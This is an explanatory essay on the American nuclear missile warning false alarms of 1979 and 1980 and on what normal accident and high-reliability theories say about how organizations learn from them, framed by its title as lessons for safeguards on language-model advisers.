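# What organizations learned from nuclear false alarms, and what this predicts for safeguards on language-model advisers

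## The American missile warning system and its false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A nuclear false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. It can happen when sensors misread a harmless event, a computer fails, or test data appear on a screen that officers use for live information. American warning systems have produced such alarms since 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and set off a warning of incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

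The best-documented false alarms occurred on 9 November 1979 and on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. Each time, screens in American command posts showed Soviet missiles that did not exist, sometimes thousands of them. Crews ran to their bombers on two of those days, and aircraft took off on two. No one launched a weapon. The military then looked for the faults and changed equipment and procedures.

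Officials and scholars have disagreed ever since about how much the organizations learned from the false alarms. Militaries and agencies now face the same question as they put safeguards around language-model advisers, which are language models that summarize, assess or recommend for officials who make the final decision. Answering it for the Cold War case requires knowing how a warning travelled from a sensor to a general, and what happened on the four days of the false alarms.

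### From the sensor to the screen

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the June alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), divides the system into three parts: sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication lines that process the data and pass them on, and command posts where officers judge what the data mean.

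The sensors worked on two different physical principles. Satellites with infrared detectors watched for the heat of a burning rocket motor. Radars on the ground then tracked the missile itself as an object in flight. The main radars were:

- the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which would be the first radar to see land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union;
- PAVE PAWS, which looked out from the east and west coasts for missiles from submarines, with two older radars covering the Gulf of Mexico;
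- PARCS, which would pick up land-based missiles late in their flight.

An event that caused a false alarm from the satellites would probably not cause one from the radars too, so officers checked each against the other. They had little time, because a land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, a submarine's missile could take less, and the first warheads might destroy many of the sensors and command posts.

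Four command posts received the warnings. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that collects missile warning data and judges whether North America is under attack, had its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center was in the Pentagon, and its alternate was at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

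These four posts received warning data by different routes, which explains much of what happened in 1980. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three, so an officer at SAC or the Pentagon could compare two reports of a submarine attack, one direct and one from NORAD. Every other sensor, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD. If a screen at SAC showed land-based missiles tracked by BMEWS, the officer there had no direct BMEWS data to check it against, though he could still see whether the satellites had detected any launches.

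NORAD did its processing on a large installation that the Air Force called 427M. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for a House committee, reports that it had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. One segment handled all messages in and out of the mountain, and the auditors considered it the most critical part. On the outgoing path, a minicomputer put the warning data into message form for the other posts. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum of 7 June, that NORAD's screens got their data by a different route. An error in the minicomputer could therefore appear at SAC, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie while NORAD's own screens showed nothing wrong.

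NORAD continuously sent a message over the lines between the posts, because a dead line might otherwise go unnoticed until an attack. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. As long as the zeros kept arriving, they showed the other posts that the line worked.

### The conferences and how often they met

When a sensor reported a possible missile, officers at the command posts joined a conference call. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the routine as it was a few years later. The Pentagon opened the call with NORAD and SAC while NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites. He then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America.

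Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference. In the first, the missile display conference, duty officers reviewed the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference followed, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to help forces survive an attack. The third, the missile attack conference, would have included the president, but no one had convened one by October 1980.

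In practice there was at least one more kind of call, known as "NUCFLASH". At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took part in a threat assessment conference. A radar on the west coast had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the officer in charge at the Pentagon had considered a NUCFLASH call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer did not make the call because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had actually detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling"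 Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) also treats the NUCFLASH call as separate from the threat assessment and missile attack conferences.

SAC also had its own procedure, which did not wait for a conference. In the 1950s and 1960s it had kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock, but by 1980 the bombers stood on the ground, where incoming missiles could destroy them. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that SAC therefore had to raise the bombers' readiness on any missile warning, however unlikely it might look afterwards. The duty officer at SAC had standing instructions to do so.

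The volume of traffic was large. Hart and Goldwater give these figures for missile display conferences:

| Period | Routine | Possible threat to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |
| Total | 3,703 | 147 |

That averages nearly seven routine conferences a day over the eighteen months, and about two a week on a possible threat. The rate of routine conferences almost tripled from 1979 to the first half of 1980.

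Most of these conferences were not false alarms in any serious sense. The routine ones all began with a real physical signal or a change in how the sensors were set up. Some sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a rocket's, and a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect some of them. Telling them apart from launches was the system's daily work. The computers and communication equipment also produced errors of their own, and NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate for the senators that this happened two or three times a year.

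Few cases went further, and Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980. Three were for the Oregon alarm of 3 October 1979 and the alarms of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. The other, on 15 March 1980, followed a real launch of four missiles by Soviet submarines in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski that the area one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

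Totals for earlier years depend heavily on what one counts. In March 1978, Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, passed on to Carter an official figure of seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. Three months later, a computer error in the PARCS system set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the third that year according to Odom (1978) in *Daily Report Item*. The two statements can both be true, since some conferences dealt with real launches, but there is no consistent series of counts to show whether false alarms became rarer after 1980.

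### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data from a software test simulating a massive Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was a planned simulation of a third world war, with hundreds of artificial launch messages, and was meant to run on an off-line backup system. The live computers automatically forwarded the warning to the other command posts, as designed.

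Brown wrote the fullest early account for Carter, and Odom (1979) forwarded it on 21 November in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown reported that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was spurious and began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, though, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies because they could see the sensor data directly. NORAD's staff began to notice them at about the same time. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no such missiles, though both were working normally. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack.

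By then, the National Security Archive's documents show, NORAD had launched ten fighters. The president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747 from which he could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the secretary of defense on board. Carter heard about the alarm late and, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, wrote on Brown's memorandum that someone should have told him immediately.

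Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted and how far it spread. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way, whereas Brown put it at "less than six" minutes. The two figures may refer to different decisions. The accounts conflict more seriously over the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told the president that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had been ordered to raise its alert. Brown's version is more credible because he was writing less than two weeks after the event, in a top-secret paper, on a point that others in the government could easily check, although he also had an interest in reassuring Carter.

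### 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980

The 1980 alarms came instead from errors in the messages NORAD sent to command posts, while its own screens showed no attack. The messages used to test the communication lines should have had zeros in the fields for the number of attacking missiles. On three days, some of those zeros randomly changed to twos, so each post received different numbers at different times. Officials later traced the errors to a faulty chip.

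| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

The numbers come from Brown's memorandum of 7 June and from *3/6 June False Indications*, a July talking paper by a NORAD operations officer (Budura, 1980). Twos in place of zeros explain nearly all of them, except the 9,000 at Fort Ritchie and the 6 at the Pentagon.

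In the first episode, on 28 May, the false numbers stayed on SAC's screen for six seconds and on Fort Ritchie's for about as long. No post took action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The alarm of 3 June lasted more than half an hour. It began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose officers said they had no sign of a launch. About two minutes after the first display, SAC's controller nevertheless sounded the klaxon that sent the alert bomber and tanker crews running to their aircraft to start the engines. Then the screen cleared. SAC's commander had the crews shut the engines down and stay on board.

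In Washington, the president's airborne command post had started preparing for an emergency take-off. According to a Pentagon fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, the submarine-launched missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens by the time the aircraft taxied into position, and the senior watch officer kept the plane there.

Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen filled again, now with 2,020 land-based missiles that BMEWS had supposedly tracked. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. By Budura's times, the duty officer there opened a missile display conference at minute 14. Shortly afterwards, his screen changed to show 220 land-based missiles as having already hit their targets.

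By this point nobody believed the warning. Officers gave Hart and Goldwater's investigators three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and staff at different posts were seeing quite different things. NORAD judged the data false about 15 minutes into the alarm, then switched off its outgoing data for several minutes.

Yet at minute 24 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In the Department of Defense memorandum, Brown wrote only that the officer raised the level and asked for NORAD's assessment. Whatever the purpose, opening a conference at that level had built-in consequences, and it caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The Atlantic Command then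 wrongly reported that it, too, had signs of submarine-launched missiles. NORAD gave its formal assessment, "no", and the conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display. SAC ended its alert one minute later, but the Pacific aircraft stayed up for several hours.

Over the next three days NORAD analysed its recordings and added software to catch the error. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping the fault would recur.

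False warnings appeared again on the afternoon of 6 June, despite the new software. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and a few seconds later false numbers appeared at the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie. SAC sounded its klaxon two minutes after the first display, as it had on 3 June, and crews again started their engines. The Pentagon opened a missile display conference in the same minute. NORAD rejected the warning about ninety seconds later, and the conference ended four minutes after the first display. False numbers kept arriving for another ten minutes, and SAC kept its alert in place until 17 minutes after the first display. NORAD then moved its warning work to a backup computer.

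### Where the accounts conflict

The clock times differ between sources. Budura puts the first false display of 3 June at 05:25. If that is Greenwich time, it is an hour earlier than the time Hart and Goldwater give. For 6 June, the two accounts differ by 11 minutes. The intervals between events match much better, so it is safer to count minutes from the first display. The order of events on 3 June is also uncertain in places. Hart and Goldwater put the take-off of the Pacific aircraft after NORAD confirmed that there was no threat, while Budura puts it shortly before NORAD's formal "no".

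Sources also disagree on the number of threat assessment conferences. The senators count four, while GAO counts five because it includes 6 June. GAO was probably mistaken. On the evening of the 6 June alarm, the White House staff memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) told Brzezinski that the call had not reached the level of a threat assessment conference, and Brown and Budura both mention only a missile display conference.

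The well-known story of Brzezinski's night-time phone call may be misdated. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, called back to say there were 2,200, and called a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive dated it to 9 November 1979. The hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 fairly well, when the false alarm showed 200 and 220 missiles at the Pentagon and 2,020 at SAC. A later National Security Archive headline gives 1,400 missiles on the screens for 9 November. The story may combine memories of the two nights, or Brzezinski's call may have taken place in June.

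### Did the organizations learn?

After the November alarm, Brown assured Carter that the system catches its errors before they spread dangerously. He wrote that people at every level had used good judgement and that the duplicate paths for warning data had given them the information they needed. On this view, a false alarm that ends within minutes is evidence of a sound system, and each repair improves it a little. The political scientist Scott Sagan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that the alarms were signs of deeper problems in the design of the command system, which officials avoided by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape.

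Organizational learning here means a lasting change in an organization's rules, equipment or assumptions that results from its experience. Someone has to record the failure, explain it, repair it and then judge whether the repair worked, and any of these steps can go wrong. We can infer little about these steps from the outcome of an alarm. For example, NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979, when the false attack appeared on its own screens. It launched none in June 1980, when the false attack did not appear on those screens and, as Budura noted, the data never triggered an alarm inside NORAD. The National Security Archive takes this difference as a sign that NORAD had learned something. Perhaps it had, but its staff had no reason to launch fighters in June either way.

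SAC crews started their bombers' engines on 3 June 1980 and again three days later in response to the same kind of error, while NORAD was running its computers in the configuration that had failed. SAC seems to have learned nothing from the first alarm. Brown would have said that SAC was right both times, because starting an engine is a small step that can be reversed, while a bomber caught on the ground is lost. Which interpretation is right depends on how the people in charge understood the first failure and what they decided to do about it.

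## Two theories of accidents in hazardous organizations

By the end of the 1980s, researchers in the United States had two different accounts of how organizations cope with dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that certain systems will sooner or later have serious accidents, however well people run them, a view known as normal accident theory. A group centred on the University of California at Berkeley studied how some organizations ran hazardous technology with very few accidents. Sagan called this group's view high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety*, where he compared the two theories by testing them on American nuclear weapons.

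### Accidents that come from the system

Perrow started from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for a university course, retells the sequence, which took thirteen seconds. Two pumps stopped, and the reactor began to lose its cooling. Emergency pumps started, but valves that workers had closed for maintenance two days earlier blocked the water. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out coolant and then failed to close. The control panel showed it as closed because the light registered the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

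Each fault was ordinary. Together they baffled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling water and so made a serious accident worse.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984; updated edition 1999), Perrow calls an accident a system accident, or normal accident, when several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, the failures follow one another along a path that the designers could foresee. Perrow compares system accidents with death, which is normal even though each person dies only once, so "normal" does not mean frequent. Piccard reports Perrow's estimates for American nuclear plants, which filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety events a year. Perrow thought that a tenth of these events were accidents in his sense, meaning that the trouble had spread to a whole subsystem, and that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system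 accidents.

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. In Perrow's example, a tanker grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi, and the gash happened to lie where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the engine room, evaporated in the heat and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the bottom of the hull and the engine room, but the two were close enough for one to arise. Complexity is a matter of degree. Piccard writes that perhaps 90 percent of the interactions in a complex system are simple and expected, compared with 99 percent in a linear one.

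The other property is tight coupling, which leaves little time or slack to stop an error. The steps in a tightly coupled system cannot be delayed, they have to happen in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Designers have to plan every buffer and substitute in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes. Some of his examples are:

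| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | dams, power grids, rail transport | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | universities, research firms, mining |

The danger lies in the top right cell, where operators do not understand what is happening and have no time to find out.

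Systems in that cell also need authority to be both decentralized and centralized. Because they are complex, the people nearest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and to depart from the manual, since whoever wrote it did not foresee this failure. But the systems are also tightly coupled, so there is no time for discussion, and one office's improvisation may upset what another is doing. Everyone therefore has to follow orders or rehearsed procedures immediately. Perrow recognized both needs and wrote that "we could not find a way to have both". He expected such organizations to be badly run whichever way they chose, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

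### Perrow on missile warning

Perrow wrote fairly calmly about NORAD, even though he put early warning in the same cell as nuclear plants. He reasoned that a system with so many spurious signals probably had its responses "worked out quite well", and he thought the alarm of 9 November 1979 bore this out. *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004) reproduces Dan Bricklin's summary of the passage, which treats the independent sensors as an example of redundancy that helped the operators. The summary adds that preparing a counterstrike against a submarine-launched attack would have taken ten minutes, so officers who rejected the alarm after six minutes had four left.

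Perrow was more critical of what happened in June 1980. NORAD knew what it had told its equipment to send to the other command posts, but had no monitor to show what the equipment actually sent. He compared this with the valve light at Three Mile Island. He also guessed that the designers had given the line-test message the format of an attack warning to make sure a message in that format could get through.

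He worked from public sources, and some of his details have not held up. For example, he repeated a newspaper report that a thousand Minuteman missiles went on low-level alert in November 1979, but Brown's account to Carter contradicts it.

The warning system also fits poorly at a single position on the chart, because some of its parts were much more tightly coupled than others. At SAC, it took only minutes to get from a number on a screen to crews running for their bombers. Launching a weapon, the step that could have started a war, was much more loosely coupled to that number because the decision went through the conferences and the president. Perrow's theory fits the crews' response better than it fits the launch decision.

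### High-reliability theory

The main proponents of high reliability theory were Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) says their conclusions rest on studies of two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid, and firefighting teams. By a rough test Roberts proposed, an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

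*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) sorts the group's findings into four supports and cites the source of each. La Porte and Consolini (1991) found that leaders gave priority to both safety and performance, and that the whole organization agreed on these goals. Rochlin and colleagues (1987) stressed redundancy, which can mean spare equipment or extra people. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop landing planes.

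Weick (1987) offered an answer to Perrow's problem of authority. If an organization trains its members thoroughly in the same assumptions, it can let them act on their own and still expect them to act alike. The shared culture then provides central control without anyone having to wait for an order. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing.

The fourth support is learning. La Porte and Consolini described organizations that closely studied their accidents, incidents and near misses. Weick and others later called the attitude behind this a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify.

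The theory does not require unusually wise people, because it assumes that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties", in Sagan's summary, quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*.

On paper, the missile warning system had most of these supports. Its leaders feared an accidental war, it had several kinds of sensors and four command posts, and its crews were disciplined and practised every day. Learning was difficult because nobody can learn about accidental nuclear war by trial and error. The organizations had to rely on near misses and simulations, and a simulation caused the false alarm of November 1979.

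### What Sagan added

Sagan picked nuclear weapons partly because they were a hard test for Perrow's theory. If good organization can prevent accidents anywhere, it should do so where the stakes are highest and money and discipline are plentiful. His findings in the archives put him closer to Perrow, though he changed the theory.

Perrow explained accidents mainly by the structure of the technology. Sagan gave more weight to conflicts of interest inside the organization. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* reproduces a table from Sagan's book in which optimists hold that safety is the priority and pessimists hold that it is one of several competing objectives. Borrie gives the example of scientists at the Sandia laboratory who proposed extra safety devices for nuclear warheads in the 1970s. The Air Force resisted because it preferred to spend its budget on new weapons. Optimists and pessimists also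 disagree about redundancy. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that added precautions make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident, and Sagan developed this argument with cases such as the 1968 bomber crash near the radar base at Thule in Greenland.

Interests matter most after a failure, when someone has to explain it. Sagan identified four obstacles to learning:

- Feedback is ambiguous. An alarm that ends after six minutes can count as a narrow escape or as proof that the checks work.
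- Blame is political. Each office has a reason to prefer an explanation that puts the fault somewhere else.
- Reports may be false or incomplete, because the people closest to the error often write the first account of it and may suffer for being honest.
- Secrecy keeps the facts from other units and outside experts who could have used them.

These obstacles can exist in any organization, even a loosely coupled one such as a post office, where an employee can hide a mistake as easily as an officer at SAC can. Evidence that the military learned badly from its false alarms would therefore support Sagan, but it would do little to support Perrow's claim that complexity and coupling make accidents inevitable. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins makes the related objection that adding interest groups and power to the theory replaces it rather than extending it.

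Three Mile Island shows how an organization can fail to learn even when nobody lies or keeps secrets. As Perrow recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier. The plant escaped damage because its reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, investigated and urged the company to warn every plant with that equipment. His memo moved slowly from office to office. A colleague asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler and got an offhand reply he couldn't interpret. The company sent out the warning after the accident. Perrow thought everyone involved had done their job as they understood it. The memo had low priority, and only hindsight showed that this was wrong.

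Two months after the accident, Babcock and Wilcox argued that one valve had failed and that the operators had then ignored correct procedure. Perrow expected owners to describe accidents this way, as what he called "discrete" accidents. A discrete accident has one cause that someone can fix, after which the system seems safer than before. If owners called it a normal accident, they would be admitting that another will happen.

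Organizations can get around some of these obstacles. American pilots and controllers did not support a confidential reporting programme that the aviation regulator ran in the late 1960s. In 1975 a new one began under NASA, which was independent of the regulator. People who reported their own errors received immunity in all but extreme cases. The programme soon received more than 4,000 reports a year. Perrow used them in his research and was struck by how frankly people admitted mistakes. He wanted a similar system for nuclear power and shipping.

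### Fixing the error or questioning the assumptions

An organization can report its errors honestly and still learn little from them. The management scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct an error within their existing assumptions, from double-loop learning, in which they question, and may revise, the assumptions that produced it. After a false alarm, replacing a failed chip is single-loop learning. Asking whether crews should start their engines when a display shows a warning that no sensor confirms would be double-loop learning, whatever the answer.

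Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka (2002), in *Learning From Organizational Experience*, applied the distinction to nuclear and chemical plants. In one case, an electrician climbed onto the roof of a shed to change light bulbs, fell through and broke several bones. The investigators noticed that workers there habitually took risks as a challenge, but concluded that the men and their supervisor had failed to follow the safety manual. They recommended a full-time safety officer, more detailed guidelines and counselling for those involved. Carroll and colleagues class this as single-loop learning because its purpose was to make people comply with rules the plant already had. They also count it as progress because it brought unsafe local habits into the open.

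Even the best plants they studied had trouble looking for causes deeper than broken equipment, human error or a poor procedure. Their explanation is more charitable than Sagan's. Managers seldom looked for deeper causes because they had no ready-made fix for them and no way to tell whether a fix had worked. An investigation that stops at a faulty part is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up, since the investigators may have stopped there because they knew how to fix the part.

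### The exchange of 1994

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate on Sagan's book, in which La Porte complained that Sagan had set up a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had described what some unusually successful organizations did, and had never promised that good management would prevent accidents everywhere.

La Porte and Rochlin also denied that the theories were true rivals. Perrow asked why some systems cannot avoid accidents forever, while they asked how organizations keep accidents rare in the meantime. Both answers can be right. A system might have a serious accident once in two hundred years because of its design, even if people ran it carefully, and once in twenty if they ran it carelessly.

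They also argued that no evidence could refute normal accident theory. An accident confirms the theory, and if none happens, a supporter can reply that one is still to come. Perrow defended his theory and welcomed the interests and politics that Sagan had added to it. Sagan maintained that the two approaches lead to different expectations about how organizations behave.

The charge that the theory cannot be refuted is fair to Perrow's book, which presents inevitability as a property of the system and "not a statement of frequency". It is less fair to his work from 1981, which counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power up to Three Mile Island and predicted about sixteen more in the next five years. Researchers could check that prediction if they agreed on what counts as a near accident. High-reliability theory has a similar weakness. If researchers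 pick organizations for their good records, an organization that has a disaster drops out of the sample instead of counting against the theory.

The argument over whether the two theories are rivals was never settled. *Human Relations* published another round in 2009, in which the rejoinder *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009) attributes to Perrow the view that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices. Even if the theories are logically compatible, this leaves a practical disagreement about where to spend additional money. High-reliability theorists would spend it on training and reporting, while normal-accident theorists would spend it on simplifying the technology or getting rid of it.

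### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs gave off a brief signal when they were lowered, as the engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines too early, so the craft crashed although every part had worked as specified.

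The alarm of 9 November 1979 was partly of this kind. The live computers worked as designed when they forwarded the test data, so more reliable computers would also have sent the false attack.

The two goals can also conflict. SAC's rule of readying its bombers on any warning guaranteed that crews would respond to false ones. Calling SAC a high-reliability organization does not show that it was safe, because the label could refer to how reliably it got ready for war.

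Leveson's other main point is that coupling is a design choice. Perrow gave each industry a fixed place on his chart, but engineers can build a looser or tighter version of the same system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. In a note that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents. If so, accident rates cannot count as evidence for the theory.

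Leveson and colleagues add that accident rates do not fit Perrow's chart. Commercial flying has very few accidents, nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, and mining is dangerous despite its low place on the chart. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow rated as low-risk. This example is unfair to Perrow, who put chemical plants in the complex and tightly coupled cell.

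They criticize high-reliability theory just as strongly. The Berkeley group observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather with few consequences. La Porte and Consolini themselves described the organizations as working with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Perrow's theory is about systems that nobody understands that well, so the carriers do not refute it.

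The sailor who may call off a landing is also a special case. Leveson and colleagues point out that he can only move the system towards a state that is almost always safe. A missile warning officer had no such option, because standing down could be disastrous if the warning was true. To choose well, he needed information from the whole system, but in June 1980 officers at different posts were looking at different numbers.

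Despite this criticism, complexity and coupling still help explain why some failures are hard to stop, if they are measured in a particular design and not across an industry. The Berkeley practices are still sensible, although they work best where people understand the technology and have time to use it cautiously. Sagan's obstacles to learning do not depend on Perrow's chart, so the criticism mostly does not affect them. Leveson does not think better engineering is enough by itself, either. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) calls for engineers and social scientists to work together on nuclear command.

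### What each theory predicts after a false alarm

Leveson and colleagues remark that one can read Sagan's near misses as a series of lucky escapes or as evidence of a well-defended system. The way an alarm ended cannot decide between the theories, but what the organization did next might. None of the authors set out their expectations step by step, though they follow fairly directly from the arguments:

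| Step | High-reliability theory | Sagan's version of normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Staff report the failure fully, including their own mistakes | Reports leave out or soften what would embarrass the people writing them |
| Explaining | Investigators look at design and procedures as well as the faulty part | Officials settle on a part or a person, and offices blame one another |
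| Repairing | Engineers remove a whole class of failures and tell other units | Engineers fix the last failure, often by adding a safeguard, and leave the design alone |
| Judging | Leaders test the repair and keep looking for weaknesses | Leaders treat the harmless ending as proof that the system is safe |

Some evidence fits both theories. Any organization would replace a faulty chip and tell the president that it had the problem under control. Better evidence comes from actions that organizations resist, such as admitting that their own procedures were at fault or changing a rule they had defended. Later failures are also useful evidence, because if a different fault produces the same false warning on the same screens, the earlier repair was too narrow.

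*Machine Failing* (2024) criticizes both theories for neglecting how militaries acquire their software. Contractors often write it with limited input from the people who will use it. Officers at NORAD could therefore learn the right lesson from a false alarm and still have no power to change the software.

Perrow's claim is harder to test this way. He expected accidents even in organizations that learn well, because failures will keep combining in new ways that nobody has had a chance to learn from. A good record of learning after 1980 would count against Sagan's pessimism but would neither support nor weaken Perrow's theory. Testing Perrow's theory would require checking whether the repairs simplified the warning system's design and gave its operators more time.

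## How the failures were recorded, explained and reported

After investigating the June 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater reported that until that month NORAD had kept no records of the false data that its own computers and communication equipment produced. They wrote that such errors occurred "with some frequency", but NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year.

NORAD knew exactly how many missile display conferences it had held because each was a formal procedure that connected several command posts. But an error that an officer recognized and dismissed at his desk might leave no trace. Engineers therefore had no file of earlier errors to consult when twos began to appear among the zeros in May 1980, and nobody today can check the estimate.

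### Gaps in the record

Most accounts omit the brief alarm of 28 May 1980, although NORAD had begun to investigate it. Two days after the 3 June alarm, Carter read a fact sheet on it, which Brzezinski (1980) then circulated. The fact sheet does not mention the May alarm, which Brown told Carter about on 7 June. Hart and Goldwater left the May alarm out of their published report, though they also wrote a classified version that may have included it. According to the National Security Archive, the public did not know about the May alarm until the archive posted Brown's memorandum in 2012.

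Published lists of the more serious alarms also start late. Hart and Goldwater listed four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980, and both their list and GAO's begin with one in October 1979. Neither includes the PARCS conference of June 1978. Odom told Brzezinski at the time that an attack had been unlikely from the start, because PARCS came near the end of the warning sequence. The senators' committee had asked them about recent false alerts, so they had no particular reason to go back to 1978. But their list does not show that a computer error had set off a threat assessment conference seventeen months before the alarm of 9 November 1979, which Brown called "a freak incident".

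The public reports also leave out some of what the forces did. On the Soviet submarine launches of March 1980, Hart and Goldwater say only that one missile had an unusual range of possible impact points. Odom told Brzezinski that SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference opened, and that the president's airborne command post had started to roll as the conference opened. He thought everyone had followed the procedures well.

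The published explanation of the Oregon alarm of 3 October 1979 is more certain than the evidence behind it. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the radar had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, GAO repeated this, and it has become the standard account. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, told Brzezinski that the cause was undetermined and warned that they might never know it. Further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look "less probable", and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles.

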